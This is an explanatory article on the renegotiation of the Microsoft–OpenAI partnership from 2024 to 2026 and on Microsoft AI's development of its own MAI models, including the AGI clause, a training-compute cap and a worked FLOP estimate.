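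The companies first had to turn Microsoft's claim on future profits into a shareholding. The Information reported in June that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to give up that claim for roughly 33% of the new company, citing a person who had spoken to OpenAI executives. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was asking for more than OpenAI would give. According to The Decoder's summary of The Information's reporting, OpenAI also wanted to reduce the 20% of revenue that it paid Microsoft, while Microsoft wanted to keep its IP rights beyond 2030 and remove the AGI clause.

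Microsoft could get its way by waiting. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft prepared to abandon high stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025) relays a Financial Times report of 18 June that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. Delay hurt OpenAI more because only OpenAI had promises to keep. But Microsoft would have hurt its own business by seriously damaging OpenAI. Azure had become a $75-billion-a-year business, and OpenAI accounted for a significant part of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists* (2025).

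OpenAI's strongest contractual threat was to declare that it had reached AGI, which would limit Microsoft's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, suggested that AGI was within sight, while his Microsoft counterpart, Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, a higher threshold.

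OpenAI's executives had also discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, which they saw as a "nuclear option". People familiar with the matter told the Journal that this could involve asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign, according to passages quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI and Microsoft Risk Open War*. The threat had some force because the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft the year before. But a complaint about exclusive computing would have been stronger before January 2025, and Axios pointed out that OpenAI could also face tighter oversight. Siegler thought OpenAI was trying to gain leverage in the talks, which is the most likely explanation. There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a complaint.

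The companies also disagreed over Windsurf, a start-up making AI tools for programmers, which OpenAI had agreed to buy for $3 billion. Windsurf competed directly with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including that of companies it acquired, so the purchase would have given Microsoft Windsurf's IP. OpenAI wanted an exception, and suggested that both companies might avoid trouble with regulators if Microsoft, as the owner of GitHub, did not get the technology.

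On the terms Axios describes, Microsoft had the better contractual case, since OpenAI was asking it to waive a right it already held. But OpenAI's commercial worry was understandable, because a start-up is worth less to a buyer who must share its technology with a rival. OpenAI never completed the purchase of Windsurf. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

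Suleyman's known dispute with OpenAI was over access to the methods behind o1. He had no reported role in the quarrel over Windsurf, the bargaining over Microsoft's stake or the antitrust threat. He mattered to the negotiations mainly because his division gave Microsoft a possible alternative to OpenAI, and Axios listed his hiring among the ways Microsoft had prepared one. The outcome also affected him because the existing contract reportedly barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030.

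The leaks may have made relations look worse than they were. The report that Microsoft might walk away appeared two days after the one about OpenAI's antitrust threat, and each story was useful to one side in the bargaining. Altman said on a New York Times podcast later in June that he had just spoken to Nadella about the future of the partnership. "There are points of tension and we certainly have those," he said, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI CEO Altman says he spoke with Microsoft CEO about future partnership*, but he added that the partnership had been very good for both companies. At the end of July, sources told Axios that reports of a frayed relationship were overblown. A person involved in the negotiations later told The Information that the people in both companies who hated the arrangement tended to be those furthest from the details.

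On 11 September 2025 the companies said in a joint statement that they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and were still working on a final contract. They did not disclose Microsoft's stake or what would happen to the AGI clause. When they signed the binding agreement on 28 October, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

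## Microsoft's effort to build its own models

The October 2025 agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, which its earlier contract had forbidden. Suleyman's division had been training large language models since spring 2024 anyway, but its first public text model performed well below OpenAI's best.

### MAI-1 and the claim of near parity

The project began with MAI-1. In May 2024 two Microsoft employees told The Information that the model would have roughly 500 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-4 had more than a trillion, and open models from companies like Meta had about 70 billion. Microsoft had trained nothing on this scale since it invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The employees said MAI-1 was a new model, not one Suleyman's team had brought from Inflection, though it might reuse some of the start-up's training data.

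Microsoft did not release MAI-1 that year. By March 2025, The Information was reporting "setbacks" and "slow progress" in Suleyman's attempt to reduce the company's dependence on OpenAI. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that while Suleyman's division worked toward "self-sufficiency", the company also sought to extend the OpenAI partnership through 2030 to keep its early access to the best models.

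A much more flattering claim came out the same month, probably from the same article in The Information. Singh's summary for Reuters, *Microsoft developing AI reasoning models to compete with OpenAI, The Information reports*, said that Suleyman's team had finished training a family of models called MAI, which did nearly as well as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on common benchmarks. The team was also training reasoning models that could compete with OpenAI's, and Microsoft was considering selling outside developers access to the MAI models later that year. The report cited one person involved in the work, who had an obvious reason to describe it favorably.

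### A "very tight second"

A month later Suleyman said publicly that Microsoft was not trying to build the best model in the world. NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* quotes him telling CNBC that his strategy was "to really play a very tight second", an approach he called "off-frontier". He said that waiting three to six months for others to go first made a model cheaper to build and let his team concentrate on particular uses. He still thought it "mission-critical" that Microsoft could do AI self-sufficiently in the long run, over periods of five and ten years.

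There is a sound argument for following the leading laboratory. The leader pays for the experiments that fail, and a follower that learns what worked can skip many of them. In the meantime, Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models. But the plan depends on learning what worked, so the missing o1 documentation was a serious problem for Suleyman's team. The alternative was to wait for someone else to publish a method, as DeepSeek did.

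Microsoft could also reduce its dependence on OpenAI by buying models from other companies. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Microsoft was working on adding internal and outside models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, partly to cut costs. According to Singh's summary, by March 2025 Microsoft was testing models from xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Meta and DeepSeek as possible replacements for OpenAI's in Copilot, and Suleyman's team was testing its own models there too. In September 2025 Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

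Paying to use Anthropic's Claude was faster than training a rival to GPT-4, and it strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position with OpenAI. It did much less for Nadella's aim of building the company's own knowledge, because customers do not learn how Anthropic trained the model.

### MAI-1-preview

On 28 August 2025 Microsoft opened its own text model, MAI-1-preview, to public testing. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* called it the division's "first foundation model trained end-to-end" and also introduced a speech model, MAI-Voice-1. MAI-1-preview is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 H100 chips, while Semafor reported that xAI had used more than 100,000 such chips for its Grok model. Microsoft planned to try MAI-1-preview on certain text tasks in Copilot.

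Suleyman told Semafor that MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight", and credited careful selection of training data and some techniques from the open-source community. But it ranked about 13th at launch on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models*.

MAI-1-preview's thirteenth place on LMArena is hard to reconcile with near parity in March, but several things could explain the gap. LMArena measures which answers people like, whereas most benchmarks have fixed questions with known answers, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Microsoft also ranked higher than thirteenth among companies, since the big laboratories each enter several models. OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models between March and August. MAI-1-preview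 may also not have been the best model in the March family.

Even so, the March claim probably overstated how good Microsoft's models were. If Microsoft had owned a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best, it would have had strong reason to show it, but five months later it showed a model that it described as a first step. Suleyman's division did not release a reasoning model until June 2026.

### The limits in the old contract

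Suleyman had worked under two restrictions that he did not mention in his April interview. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* confirmed on 6 November 2025 that, as part of its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI. The Information reported that this restriction ran until 2030, according to The Decoder's summary. Goldman and Kahn described the second restriction, a cap on the computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called it "a big limitation" for a company as large as Microsoft.

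The two limits probably worked together. Lawyers would struggle to say whether a given research project counted as work on AGI, but engineers can count arithmetic. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, a model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, the size reported for MAI-1, on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). For a mixture-of-experts model, this calculation should include only the parameters used for each token.

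Goldman and Kahn wrote that the contract measured the limit in FLOPS, the number of calculations "per second". This measure of a computer's speed is often confused with the total number of operations, which a cap on the size of a model has to count. If each H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, 15,000 of them would need 58 days to reach a total of 3 × 10^25, and half as many would need 116 days. Only a limit on the total would have stopped Microsoft from training the model, because under a limit on speed it could have used fewer chips for longer.

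Neither company has published the value of the cap, so nobody outside can tell how close MAI-1 or MAI-1-preview came to it.

### The October 2025 agreement

The new contract dealt with most of the disputes of the previous eighteen months. OpenAI and Microsoft published a summary of its terms.

| Dispute | Before | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, but an independent expert panel must verify it |
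| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2030, with conflicting accounts of what AGI would change | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods | In dispute | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Forbidden | Allowed, alone or with other companies |
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services |
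| Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits | Up to a cap | A stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion |

The third row is the most relevant to the dispute over o1. The documentation Suleyman wanted fits well among the confidential methods that the agreement calls "research IP", which also includes models OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. The rights Albergotti's sources had described in 2024 were narrower and did not cover experimental work far from the market. OpenAI could no longer easily argue that a method was off limits on the grounds that the product had not yet launched.

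However, Microsoft's rights to methods expire sooner than its rights to models, and the boundary between the two isn't obvious. Research IP excludes model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so the shorter deadline does not apply to them. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o1 was arguably a kind of fine-tuning. If so, Microsoft might keep its rights to the code for longer than its rights to the explanation. The summary also doesn't include how much time OpenAI's staff must spend explaining anything, which was half of what Suleyman had been angry about.

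Microsoft got most of what it wanted on AGI. OpenAI's board could no longer trigger the AGI clause alone, and a declaration would not cut Microsoft off from later models. Once the panel agreed with a declaration, however, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its access to methods, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with it. The compute limit also remained in a new form. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds, though the companies said these were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The limit did not apply to models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's IP.

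OpenAI got the conversion into a public-benefit corporation that it wanted, with Microsoft receiving close to the 33% stake that OpenAI had reportedly offered in June. Microsoft's stake was 32.5% before recent funding rounds diluted it to 27%. OpenAI had also wanted to reduce the 20% revenue share, but it only got more time to pay. The published terms contain no general exemption for acquisitions, the subject of the Windsurf dispute, although they exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights.

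### The revision of April 2026

The new arrangement lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026 to "simplify our partnership". The immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

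OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The AGI clause is gone, so the expert panel lost its main purpose before it had ruled on anything. OpenAI will still pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, now up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure.

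### Microsoft's models in 2026

In a March 2026 reorganization, Nadella put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of Copilot and left Suleyman to concentrate on frontier models and "superintelligence", GeekWire reported. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), by August Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team, which Suleyman had led when he announced it in November 2025. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in September, when Herrera interviewed him about cooperation between laboratories on safety (*Microsoft AI chief*, 2026).

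On 2 June 2026, Suleyman announced seven in-house models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), including MAI-Thinking-1, the division's first reasoning model, which Microsoft considered comparable to Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6. He told Semafor that Microsoft was now "neck and neck" with the best models of a few months earlier. In April 2025 he had recommended staying about that far behind the leaders. He also said that he did not allow his team to use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that, within weeks of the announcement, Microsoft was routing some features of its apps to MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

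Microsoft's next base model narrowed the gap further. A base model is the product of pre-training, before a company teaches it to reason or follow instructions. Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Suleyman told employees that day that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). He said the comparison drew on technical information that Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. The companies had earlier fought over Microsoft's access to that information.

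Suleyman was more modest in November, when he published a score on OpenAI's test set. The test measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower scores are better. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reported that Microsoft's model scored 0.819, which Suleyman put "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already replaced. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8.

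Microsoft AI's latest releases compete mainly on price. Its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, published on 17 November 2026, reports that the coding model MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price.

### Why progress was slow before 2026

Suleyman has blamed the contract, saying in June 2026 that it had taken the October agreement for Microsoft to be "sort of set free" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). The timing supports his account. Microsoft announced its Superintelligence team nine days after signing the agreement and MAI-Thinking-1 followed seven months later. Suleyman told Semafor that "we got here in six months".

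But his team was reportedly already training reasoning models by March 2025. The cap may not have ruled out a model like MAI-Thinking-1 either, unless it was quite low. That model has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion per token, and Microsoft pre-trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the total for the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model. A limit on the size of each model would also have allowed small experiments, which is how laboratories learn most of their methods.

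Poor execution would explain the gap between what people inside Microsoft were saying in March 2025 and what the company released. Fifteen months passed between the first report of MAI reasoning models and the release of one, and The Information's account of setbacks also suggests poor execution. Some of the delay was outside the team's control, though, because it lacked OpenAI's documentation and a large supply of chips. Nadella left Suleyman in charge of the models when Suleyman lost Copilot, so the change was probably not a judgment on how he had managed them.

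The third possibility is that Microsoft wanted only a hedge against losing OpenAI. Nadella's remark about not spending compute on "duplicative" work supports this, as does the small number of chips behind MAI-1-preview. Suleyman's talk of a "very tight second" is weaker evidence, because in April 2025 he was under a contract that would have made any other strategy difficult. But he repeated the argument a year later, when the contract no longer required it. *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". A hedge fits less well with the 2024 plans for MAI-1, or with Suleyman's reported job of replacing OpenAI's services.

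Progress was probably slow mainly because Microsoft treated its own models as a hedge. Nadella decided how many chips the division got, and he had little reason to give it more while OpenAI's models were available and the contract with OpenAI capped what Suleyman could train. The cap made caution easier to justify, but there is no public evidence that it stopped a particular model. Neither the hedge nor the cap explains the optimistic reports of March 2025. The most likely explanation for those is that the team was further behind than its members thought.
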